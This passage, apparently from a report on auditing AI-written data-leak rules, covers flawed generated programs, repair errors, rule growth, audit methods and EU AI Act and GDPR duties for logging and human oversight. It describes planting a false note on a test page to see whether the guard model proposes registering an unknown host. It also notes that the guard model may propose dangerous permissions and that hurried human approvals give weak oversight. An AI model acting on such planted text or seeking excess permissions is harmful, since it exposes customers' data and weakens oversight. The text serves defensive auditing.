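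Even a program with none of the ten weaknesses may fail to stop a leak. One published program, meant to protect private data, searches for phrases such as "bypass security" and "hide confidential", and for files moved to places such as a public folder. It would allow a web request with an order number in the address. An auditor can find that problem only by running the program on real leaks.

Repairs can also introduce mistakes. One published program checks whether an email with health data is encrypted. The auditor reported that the program wrote sensitive data to a log, but the published code doesn't write to a log. It also reported an error in the pattern for "s/mime", an email encryption standard, but the old and new patterns match the same text in Python. The repaired program looks for "encrypt" only as a whole word, so it no longer recognises "encrypted" and would probably flag some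 protected emails. Replaying ordinary emails after each repair would have exposed this mistake.

EVOLVE's collection of rules can also grow quickly. In one test on 252 cases, it grew from 21 programs at the first measurement to 84 at the last, even though EVOLVE merges similar ones. A person could read 84 short programs, but a busy company might soon have thousands.

An audit of the whole process should therefore cover more than the code. For the invented shop, the auditor could have the current guard model write new rules from the evidence of old leaks. The wording may differ from the old rules, so the auditor should compare the decisions both sets make on the same recorded requests. The auditor could also add a note to a test page falsely claiming that the unknown host belongs to the courier, and check whether the guard model proposes to register that host.

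The auditor can find wider patterns by comparing rule records. If staff withdrew 2 of 40 rules written with one prompt and 12 of 40 written with the next, the new prompt is probably worse. The auditor should look at rejected drafts too, because the guard model may be proposing dangerous permissions that only the later checks stop. The auditor should also check approval times, because approvals provide little protection if a member of staff approved 30 rules in five minutes.

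### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention generated rules, but a company could hardly trace how a high-risk system had changed without logging changes to its rules.

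Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations proves none of this, because it doesn't show what the person understood.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as certain medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities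 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

According to *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months once the duties apply. The same minimum applies to companies that provide the systems. Zhao writes that technical standards for the logs were still unfinished in September 2026.

The invented shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk, because answering questions about parcels isn't a listed use, but a similar agent that ranked job applicants probably would be.

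The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more likely to affect the shop, because it covers personal data whether or not an AI system is involved. Article 33(5), as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to document every personal data breach, including the facts, the effects and the remedial action. The six leaks probably count as breaches, since each order number refers to a customer. The rule's record would cover the remedial action and some of the facts, but the shop would still have to add whose data leaked and how that affected them.
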